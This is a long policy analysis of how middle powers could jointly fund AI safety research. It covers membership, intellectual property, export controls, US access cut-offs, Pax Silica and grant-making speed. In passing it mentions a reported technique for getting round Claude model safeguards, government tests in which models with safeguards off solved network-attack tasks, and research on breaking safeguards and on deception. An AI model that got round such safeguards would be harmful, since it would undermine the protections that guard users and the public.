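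It has also slowed the call down. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived by 22 October and that the deadline had moved from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids is weak evidence of a problem on its own, since bidders often wait until the last few days. The clearer evidence is a second extension on 5 November, which moved the deadline for the smaller projects to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Under EU law, governments were supposed to make those commitments, at least provisionally, before the call opened.

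Some bidders have responded by spreading a single project over several countries. Nokia and four other companies plan one gigafactory with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The companies may have good technical reasons for this, such as access to electricity, but the design also lets them seek money from four governments.

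There may also be no project to pay for, even if a government has promised the money. *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Vodafone and the web host Ionos have left the German construction company Hochtief's AI consortium.

Middle powers outside the EU have even less to gain from hosting rules like these. Organisations from countries that share the EU's values may join a bid, but the equipment must be in an EU country, according to Agence Europe. A safety fund could avoid most of these disputes by renting computing time and letting researchers use it remotely. Its members could then divide the hours in whatever proportions they chose.

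### Who may use the results

Publishing findings openly is the simplest rule and usually the best one for safety research, even though it encourages free riding. The main exception is findings that could help someone cause harm.

A patent also makes an invention public, but the owner can stop others from using it or charge them a fee. Joint ownership by several governments would be awkward because national laws differ. In Britain, a co-owner normally needs the other owners' consent to license a patent, while a co-owner in the United States does not. Patents take years to obtain, and European law does not allow them for mathematical methods or computer programs as such, which make up much of what alignment researchers produce. The Alignment Project's rule, under which teams own their inventions and give the fund a free licence, is much easier to administer.

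A jointly owned frontier laboratory would have more to protect. Abecassis and colleagues point out that leading AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets, because a patent application would reveal how they train their models. They want any agreement to protect both the secrets that members develop together and what each partner already owned. But a secret loses its value once any member leaks it, and outside researchers cannot repeat an experiment without knowing how the laboratory trained the model.

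Members would also have to decide whether they all get the same rights to the results. ITER's members share the project's intellectual property, though most pay only about 9% of the cost. Abecassis and colleagues consider both equal rights for all members and licences whose scope depends on each member's contribution. Brookings supports a principle similar to the second option for industrial AI, called "contribution-for-access", and would make continued access depend on continued payment. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki suggest that members hold shares and receive dividends from models the laboratory sells, while all participants can use its data and research.

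Scaled rights make more sense for a laboratory that sells models than for a fund that supports safety research. A fund would probably earn little from licences, and there is no sensible way to give South Korea 5.6% of a method for detecting deception. Charging outside companies for the method would discourage them from using it.

Computing time is easier to divide. If the five members in the invented example bought 10 million hours on AI chips and divided them by contribution, the EU would receive 6.25 million hours and South Korea 560,000. But British teams, with 40% of the best proposals, would get only 11.9% of the hours. Dividing computing time this way could bring back geographic return even in a fund that awarded grants on merit, so the fund would need to award computing time together with the grants.

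## Choosing trusted members and managing dependence on the United States

Every member that receives a joint fund's unpublished results could leak them, and a member that pays a large share of the budget could wreck the fund by leaving. Governments usually respond to these risks by promising to work only with "trusted partners", but they mean different things by the phrase. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from a ban on foreign access to an AI model, all of them American companies and agencies. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that in the same month an Emirati minister described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". The founders of a research fund would need to define the phrase so that officials could check whether a country qualifies.

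### What a trusted member has to do

*Research security* means protecting research from theft, foreign interference and unwanted military use. Funders look at who employs each applicant, who else pays them and whether their institution works for a foreign army. Since 2024, Canada's federal research agencies have refused grants in sensitive fields, including AI, if anyone on the team has ties to an institution on a government list of military and security-linked organisations. Britain requires many foreign researchers to get clearance before they work on subjects with possible military uses. It exempts citizens of EU countries, Canada, Japan and South Korea, so it already treats researchers from the other four natural core members as low-risk.

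If each member of a joint fund vetted applicants under its own rules, a team could pass in the United Kingdom and fail in Canada. The members could agree on one minimum check, have the country where the lead applicant works carry it out, and accept each other's results. A project on the mathematics of training probably needs little more than the Alignment Project's checks for fraud and financial instability. Vetting every doctoral student on such a project would delay the grant and protect very little, since the team intends to publish its work.

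Research on unreleased models needs much more protection, because someone who copies a model's weights can use the model indefinitely. The members could store the weights in one well-guarded data centre and have researchers send their experiments there, so that a team in Seoul would get its measurements without holding the weights. A government that wanted its own copy would have to show the other members who could access it and how its machines recorded that access.

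Some findings are dangerous even when shared without model weights. A cheap way to strip the safeguards from a popular model, for example, would interest criminals as much as defenders. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the company first and publish after an agreed delay, so the company has time to fix it. This works for a closed model, which the developer can update for all users at once, but works badly for an open-weight model because people who have downloaded the vulnerable version can keep it. The members would have to decide in advance who may withhold a result, and each government involved in a decision to withhold one would have to be able to keep it secret.

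Export controls matter mainly for results that are withheld from publication. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and nearly all EU countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on technology with military uses. Its members generally exempt basic research and published information. But if a team decides not to publish a method of cyberattack, emailing it to a colleague in another member country may count as an export that needs a licence. National rules also favour different countries. The main general licence in the EU's 2021 export law covered Britain, Canada and Japan but not South Korea. A fund would need standing licences for named institutions, or an export office could delay an urgent warning.

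A trusted member also has to keep paying. A multi-year budget line is better evidence that it will than a declaration, and payment in advance is better still. To protect researchers if a member stops paying, the fund could sign only grants that it can already cover in full. That would protect existing projects but could not guarantee another funding round, which is where the Alignment Project fell short.

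### Small groups, broad groups and tiers

Adding members to a fund makes missed payments more likely but less disruptive. It also makes leaks more likely, and a single leak can still do serious harm. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of paying in any year and a 2% chance of leaking something important, independently of the others. The chance that every member pays for three years running is 46% with five members and only 16% with twelve. But if everyone contributes equally, one missed payment costs the smaller fund 20% of its annual budget and the larger one about 8%. The chance of at least one leak in a year rises from about 10% with five members to more than 21% with twelve.

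In practice, members would not contribute equally, and no number of small members could make up for the EU leaving. Adding countries would still bring more languages, more applicants and more political cover. It would also slow decisions, and some new members would be tempted to let the others pay.

*Tiered membership* allows a fund to be broad where it pays for open research and narrow where it handles secrets. It might work as follows:

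| Tier | Examples of research | Who could take part | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Alignment theory, statistical methods, tests in different languages | All members, with partners elsewhere | Fraud, conflicts of interest, competence |
| Controlled | Tests of unreleased models, details of recent incidents | Members with approved laboratories | Background checks, secure accounts, agreed delays before publication |
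| Closed | Working cyberattacks, defences for model weights | A few governments and their chosen institutions | Security clearance, standing export licences |

Tiers can cause resentment, since a country in the outer tier pays into the fund but never sees its most sensitive work. Governments may also use security as an excuse to favour their own researchers. It would help to classify each project first and then admit any member that passes the checks for it. South Korea might then join closed work on protecting chips even if it stayed out of closed work on cyberattacks.

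Brookings sensibly proposes letting members run their own national projects and do business with companies from the United States or China, as long as they keep shared assets for the coalition's use and make no deals that weaken its security. Some members distrust each other. Japan and South Korea, which Brookings wants at the centre of an industrial coalition, have unresolved concerns about sharing technology.

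### What governments have signed

Ministers have promised cooperation more often than money. On 28 April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that the UK would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. UK AISI had just shown that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute. Reuters reported only one concrete step, a plan to publish guidance in July on evaluating models. Kendall added that this cooperation should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States.

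In June, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the *International AI Safety Report*. Journalists could repeat what people said but not name them. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, participants thought that middle powers, perhaps with Canada in the lead, could gain real influence over AI companies. One adviser complained that Mark Carney's Davos speech had produced little follow-up, and thought nothing would happen if Carney now called for a pause in AI development. Another participant, recently back from California, reported that worried employees at the leading companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". This second-hand, anonymous account is weak evidence of what those employees think.

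At the G7 summit that same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States. Some people in Ottawa hoped Prime Minister Carney would organise an independent group, but he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition.

Canada has since signed several agreements. On 13 October it renewed an AI security partnership with the UK. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists the priorities as sharing information on frontier AI, evaluation methods, resilience and technical standards. These priorities do not include a joint research budget. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. On 30 October Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future" in Montréal. The general commitments in their *Joint Statement* (2026) concern supply chains, industry and foreign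 policy.

The Paris declaration followed in November. Its signatories accepted that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, also signed it (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

Much larger sums already cross these borders through Horizon Europe, but no government has yet connected that money to the declarations on AI safety.

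### Dependence on American chips

Most of the chips a fund's researchers would use come from American companies, even when the data centre is in Europe or Asia. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots, has 44 investors but still plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. US export rules also cover some equipment that other countries make with American technology. Brookings warns that the United States could respond to a middle-power coalition by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening cloud contracts or imposing tariffs on semiconductors.

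A grant fund is less exposed to US restrictions on computing than a joint laboratory. Even ten million chip-hours a year would require only about 1,140 chips running day and night, less than 5% of the chips in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. The United States could block the next upgrade but could not easily take back machines already in Germany. Renting from an American cloud company is riskier because the company would have to obey a US order to cut off its customers.

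Brookings suggests that middle powers buy chips together, keep reserves, support manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and train smaller specialised models. A research fund could sensibly reserve time on public computers, but it should leave funding chip factories to programmes with budgets many times larger.

American companies in turn depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for memory, specialised materials and the machines that print chip patterns. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy see this dependence as leverage that could keep a country's access to AI open. Brookings would rather not use it to apply pressure, for fear of provoking the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Such leverage makes sense for protecting a whole economy's access to AI, but threatening chip supplies over a few hundred research grants would be reckless.

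### The June 2026 directive

Access to company models is a harder problem, because a supplier can withdraw it in an afternoon. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable has safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos lacks some of those safeguards and went to a limited group. By early June, Anthropic had given governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos and, after weeks of negotiation, had offered it to the EU.

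At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

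The government did not explain its security concern in detail. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was largely asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, known weaknesses, and said that other public models could find them too. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this account, and the government published no evidence that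 outsiders could use to check it.

The legal basis was also new. The department relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. If the new interpretation survives, a researcher in Paris who queries a controlled American model is receiving an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

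Officials let the American "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the directive's controls on both models on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had promised, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), a very different sense of the word from the one used in safety research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the cut-off.

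At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, so the pressure went beyond the administration's long-running quarrel with Anthropic.

The way access was lost is more worrying than the 19-day interruption itself, which would not ruin a one-year research project. The EU lost its access within days of Anthropic's offer, and the first exemption restored access only to American organisations. Moving staff to California would not have helped, because a German researcher at Stanford would have lost access just like one in Munich. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence and cooperation that everyone would need in a shared crisis.

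### When a company withholds a model

Middle powers can lose access to American AI models without any order from Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and relies on their goodwill. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, according to a Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got early access. The newspaper called it the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

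British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". Anthropic's decision is only one case, which the company had not explained, and is weak evidence for that conclusion. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at around the same time. But access was slow and uneven even when a company was willing to give it. The EU's cybersecurity agency had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5, after months of talks.

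Governments could make testing compulsory for any company that wants to sell in their markets, as the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex urged after the Mythos 5.1 report. The EU is large enough to try this, but if a smaller country did, companies might release their models there later. In a paper on the June cut-off, the University of Surrey recommends guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. For instance, the United States might promise that a few named institutes would keep their access for safety testing, whatever restrictions applied to other foreigners. A later administration could break that promise, but it would be openly letting down an ally.

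A research fund can also limit the damage through the projects it chooses. Teams could test models from several companies, save the outputs and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. Researchers would be wise to download the models they need before any such rule takes effect.

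### Pax Silica and American consent

Middle powers don't need US legal permission to give grants to universities, but they may still want to avoid a quarrel with an ally that supplies their chips and helps defend them. The main American framework for AI cooperation is Pax Silica, a pact launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models.

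Japan, South Korea and the UK have joined Pax Silica, and the EU signed in late June 2026 after France initially objected. Canada has not joined, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Sources disagree about the total. Brookings counts 24 signatories, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21. Another text, the AI Opportunity Statement, drew 35 signatories in June.

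China launched a competing body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, on 17 July, when Xi Jinping promised to cooperate through it with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia (Chatham House, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026). The organization had 29 founding members. Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew to have joined both groups.

On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft called signing the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment" and told countries to "choose deliberately". It said they could not combine signing with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the aim was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not learn when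 the department meant to send it. The department declined to comment.

The official was talking about China's organisation, but the draft never names China, so Brookings fears that the wording could also cover an independent effort by middle powers. The fear is reasonable, although the *Pax Silica Declaration* itself gives Washington little basis for objecting, since it contains no rule against joining other groups. Governments use the declaration to state shared aims on investment, technology protection and supply chains, and to recognise the value of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. It creates no grant programme for safety research, so a fund for such research would not duplicate anything in it. A joint laboratory would be harder to defend on this ground, because the declaration lists frontier models and computing among the areas for partnership.

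In the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States proposed working groups on five subjects, including technology security. The State Department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

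The UK signed this text less than five weeks after renewing its partnership with Canada. It clearly sees no conflict between the two, and Washington evidently tolerates bilateral work on AI safety. A fund's members could reduce the remaining risk by briefing American officials early, publishing most of their results and inviting the American safety institute to observe without a vote.

### How much independence to seek

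The most ambitious proposal for reducing dependence on the United States is the Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which calls for middle powers to build their own frontier models. This would best protect members against another cut-off, but it would cost far more than a fund, take years and give Washington the most reason to object.

Brookings prefers "modular sovereignty," in which middle powers would work inside Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's and alongside it where they need their own capabilities. They would share expensive things such as large training runs, testing and data, and leave applications to national companies. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet and customers with binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little capital and no single party responsible for a product. A safety research working group with no budget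 could easily end up like Gaia-X.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy would base strategy on how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best systems stay ahead of cheap alternatives. These two variables produce four possible futures. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is wide, so the United States has both the means and a motive to restrict its best models. A safety fund would then need guaranteed access to those models and well-equipped testers of its own. If the gap stayed narrow, most teams could work on open-weight models and American consent would matter much less. Theory and better testing methods would be useful either way, so they are good first investments for a fund that cannot know which future it will face.

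Belfield's proposal would have the United States lead an allied project to build frontier models. Members would get easier access to American chips and models and would not have to worry about American objections. But the proposal dates from 2024, before the June directive, and looks riskier now. If the United States hosted the chips and made most of the decisions, its partners would have even less protection from a sudden change in American policy than they have as customers.

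Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from December, argues that the UK can use its G20 presidency to promote safer AI but needs the United States and China on board. Two months earlier, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had urged Britain to help advance cooperation among middle powers. The two recommendations are compatible, because different kinds of cooperation need different partners:

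| Joint activity | American cooperation | Chinese cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for theory and research on open-weight models | Helpful | Helpful |
| Tests of companies' unreleased models | Necessary for American models | Necessary for Chinese models |
| Building a frontier model | Necessary for most of the chips | Unnecessary |
| Worldwide limits on developers | Necessary | Necessary |

Chatham House is right about limits on developers, since an agreement without the two countries that make nearly all the strongest models would restrain very little, but that is no reason to delay a grant fund. Brookings' approach fits such a fund best because it lets middle powers own their research programme while they negotiate with Washington over what only American companies and officials can provide.

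### Research that could include Chinese scientists

Scientists from rival countries have already agreed on much of what safety researchers should study. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, including researchers from leading American companies and from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The resulting Singapore Consensus divided the work into assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The priorities in this document and its 2026 edition are not binding on governments.

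Risk assessment is the easiest area for joint work. Chinese and European teams could develop statistical methods for rare failures together, or check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Mandarin. Sharing a method for measuring whether a model can help build a weapon might be harmless, but the teams should keep the most revealing test questions and answers separate because sharing those would be harmful.

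Joint work on building trustworthy systems is more delicate, because a better understanding of training can also produce stronger models, and the usual objection is that China would gain from it. Excluding Chinese scientists from a team that publishes its results would deny them only the practical skill that people pick up by working together, since Chinese developers will read the results anyway. That skill is worth protecting in a project on efficient training, but much less so in one on the mathematics of deception. Chinese developers would also help a team trace a fault to its cause, because they know how they trained the open-weight models that researchers elsewhere rely on.

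In control research, Chinese scientists may be essential to work on verification. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit dangerous training runs, each would want to confirm the other's compliance without revealing its own secrets, and neither would trust a method that its own experts had not examined. But a fund should keep research on hacking tools, breaking safeguards or defending model weights from spies within the closed tier.

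Chinese scientists could take part in the open tier without China joining the fund. Each side would pay its own researchers, and the fund would send no money, unreleased models or confidential reports to Chinese institutions. Canada would probably need to check every such team against its list, and some well-qualified laboratories would fail. Working with individual scientists would also be easier to defend in Washington than a formal link with China's new organisation, which is the kind of tie the State Department's draft letter was meant to discourage.

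## Whether a joint fund could choose projects and hire researchers fast enough

A joint fund could be too slow to be useful even if it had willing members, fair rules and Washington's goodwill. When the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA consulted people who work on AI and hacking, respondents described threat scenarios that went out of date while a project was still in preparation, and tests whose baselines were obsolete before the results were final.

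### From setting priorities to payment

Most grants go through the same steps whoever pays for them, and nearly every step gets slower when several governments have to agree:

| Step | Work involved | Why several governments take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Funders choose the problems they want solved | Each ministry wants its own topics in the call |
| Applications | Teams write proposals | Teams must check several sets of eligibility rules |
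| Screening | Staff reject ineligible and weak proposals | National security checks differ |
| Review | Experts score the rest and discuss them | Members want their own experts on the panel |
| Decision | A board approves the winners | Finance ministries look at where the money is going |
| Contract | The fund and the host institution agree terms | Rules on audits and inventions differ |
| Payment | The money reaches the team | Payments cross borders and budget years |

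Suppose a government takes between two and ten weeks to approve a document, with every length equally likely. One government takes six weeks on average, while five governments working at the same time take an average of nearly nine, because they must wait for the slowest. Approving three documents (the priorities, the list of winners and the contract) one after another would take one government an average of 18 weeks and five governments 26. If each document instead goes from one capital to the next, a single approval takes an average of 30 weeks.

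The members could avoid most of this delay by approving the priorities and a standard contract once, for several years, and leaving individual grants to the fund's staff. That would probably save more time than hurrying the reviewers, but no minister could then stop an award that looked bad at home.

One respondent, from an American philanthropy, estimated that it takes about five months at best to get from a funding call to payment. The bottlenecks were board approval and payments to organisations outside the United States. A joint fund could need similar approval from every member government, and most of its payments would cross a border. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to the public announcement of its winners.

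The five months also exclude the wait for a call to open. Competitive calls are usually annual, according to OECD work cited by the Paris Peace Forum. With annual calls, a researcher who has an idea at a random point in the year waits six months on average before the five months begin.

The ten-country consultation began with a roundtable in Paris in February 2026. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA quote respondents anonymously, including an independent researcher in Switzerland and an official in Türkiye, and do not say how many people they consulted or how they chose them. Such a consultation can show that an obstacle exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Its evidence is most convincing on slowness, which funders acknowledged as well as researchers.

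### How quickly models change during a grant

UK AISI estimates how long cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

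At the faster rate, if the best models can do one-hour tasks when a call opens, they can do two-hour tasks when the money arrives five months later, and 12-hour tasks when a one-year project ends. At the slower rate, they would be able to do tasks of a little over four hours by the end of the project. The estimate of the faster rate relies on few long tasks, as only six take an expert eight hours or more. But leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

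Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends and completed the test's longest tasks so reliably that AISI could no longer measure the limit of their abilities. AISI built harder tests that simulate attacks on whole networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved the hardest of these tests in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt.

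The closest newer evidence on doubling times is about software work. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had found that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every four months. It added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by the METR staff who did the work (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

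In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A fund that takes five months to pay is therefore about one doubling behind when its researchers start work. How much this matters depends on the project. A study of whether a particular model can break into a hospital network may be useless a year later, but a statistical method for finding rare failures, or a proof about how training shapes behaviour, should stay useful. A joint fund needs a fast way to fund work that dates quickly, and could run an ordinary competition for the rest.

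### How much reviewers disagree

Slow selection may not reliably find the best proposals, which makes it harder to defend. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, and asked 43 reviewers to judge 25 real applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on which reviewer received an application than on the research it proposed.

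The NIH had eventually funded all the applications, some at once and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The experiment therefore tested whether reviewers could tell excellent proposals from good ones, which is harder than telling good from bad.

In a study of grant review, discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together but did not make different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. If five countries in a joint fund each ran their own panel, they would probably have to bargain over five different rankings. A single joint panel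 would avoid the bargaining, although another panel might have chosen different winners.

Other studies are less discouraging. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from reviewers or circumstances. The funders' averages were moderate, between 0.50 and 0.65. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only 3% of the disagreement, so replacing them would reduce it very little. Clearer criteria should help somewhat more.

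*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers in an EU scheme that supports researchers' careers, even before they met to discuss the applications. That scheme is closer to a multinational fund than the NIH is, though the high standard of its applications may explain part of the result. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that a good score is a poor guide to how much a project will produce.

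Adding reviewers makes an average score more reliable, at a predictable rate:

reliability of *k* reviewers = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one reviewer. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a value of 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund. At that value, a panel needs nine reviewers to reach 0.75, the usual standard for "good" reliability. Nine reviews for each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications would mean 7,200 reviews from a small field in which many of the experts were presumably applicants. Giving nine reviews only to each of the 101 shortlisted proposals would reduce the total to about 900, which several governments might manage together.

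### What a partial lottery would change

Reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Chance may explain part of that gap, because two reviewers will often agree on rejection if most applications fall below the cutoff.

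*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) reports that the researchers who ran the NIH experiment suggested a modified lottery, in which reviewers would remove the weak proposals and a draw would decide among the others. A joint fund could use a milder version. With 100 sound proposals and money for 60, it might fund the 20 that all the reviewers admire and draw lots among the remaining 80 for the other 40 grants, giving each a 50% chance.

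Drawing lots among near-equal proposals would save the weeks that panels spend arguing over them. It would also suit a fund whose members compare how much each receives, because a draw cannot favour a country. A member's expected funding would depend mostly on how many sound proposals its researchers submitted.

However, a draw rewards people for submitting many proposals, which takes little effort when AI can write them, so the fund would have to limit each team to one entry. The first review would also have to screen out capability research presented as safety work. A minister may find it awkward to tell parliament that the fund awarded money by lottery.

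The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, has drawn lots among proposals that passed a quality threshold, according to the Paris Peace Forum. This shows that a respected funder can run a lottery, but not whether the winners do better or worse research than projects chosen by a panel. A joint fund could study this by comparing the later results of projects its panel chose with those of projects drawn by lot.

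A lottery would not help proposals that reviewers reject for crossing disciplines. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua reported in *Nature* in 2016 that the more interdisciplinary a proposal is, the less likely it is to be funded. The disadvantage shrinks when funders do not organise assessment by discipline. This suggests that the review process causes part of it, although interdisciplinary proposals may also be harder to write well. Alignment research draws on economics, statistics and physics, so a joint fund should have experts from each relevant field agree on one assessment. If they scored a proposal separately, each might mark it down for the parts they did not understand.

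### Faster ways to give grants

Private funders have saved time by using simpler processes. The Astralis Foundation designed its first application form to take under an hour, assessed proposals as they arrived, and promised a final decision within eight weeks. Coefficient Giving needed six weeks for its grant to Resolution. A government fund would need more checks, but it could copy parts of these processes.

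Standing panels meet on fixed dates all year, so the fund does not have to recruit reviewers for each call. ARIA, the British research agency that also backs the Alignment Project, runs a rolling call in a programme on secure cooperation between AI agents. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists nearly £50 million in backing for the programme and says it awards grants quarterly. Quarterly decisions would cut the average wait for a deadline from six months under an annual call to six weeks.

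ARIA also relies on programme directors, as the American agency ARPA does. The members of a joint fund could agree on a director's field and spending limit, then review the director's choices afterwards. This design is probably the fastest and the best at backing unusual ideas, because only one person has to be convinced. But it also makes the fund depend on that person's taste and friendships. Appointing several directors of different nationalities, with fixed terms and a duty to publish their reasons, would reduce this risk.

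With *renewable small grants*, a team might get £50,000 for four months, then more money if the early results were promising. The fund could then judge actual work, which should be easier than predicting results from a proposal. Short grants suit teams whose salaries are already covered and who need computing time or extra help. They are a poor way to support a doctoral student or to persuade someone to leave a permanent job.

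The fund could also approve universities in advance. If it had already checked a university's accounts, security and bank details and signed a standard contract, a new project there would need only a short annex. That would deal with the foreign-payment bottleneck, and governments could complete the checks and contracts before choosing any projects.

### Whether enough good researchers exist

A faster fund could also run out of good projects sooner. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted teams in its first round, so the field could have used at least some more money. At the same average of £450,000 per project, funding all 41 would have cost about £18 million. A fund spending £100 million a year would need about 220 projects of that size each year, so it would have to attract newcomers or accept many proposals that did not make the Alignment Project's shortlist.

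Extra funding may raise researchers' pay more than their number. Suppose all funders together double their spending on salaries. If a 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more researchers, pay and the number of researchers each rise by about 41%. If it attracts only 0.25% more, the number rises by 15% and pay by 74%, so most of the new money goes to higher pay for existing researchers. Higher pay will probably attract few extra researchers in the first year, because people take years to train, and more later if they expect the money to last.

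Competition from companies makes hiring harder. According to the Paris Peace Forum, funders and journals still reward researchers for staying within one discipline, which gives people who understand both AI and security a reason beyond pay to leave for company laboratories. Even Coefficient Giving did not assume recruitment would succeed, and made part of its grant to Resolution depend on hiring.

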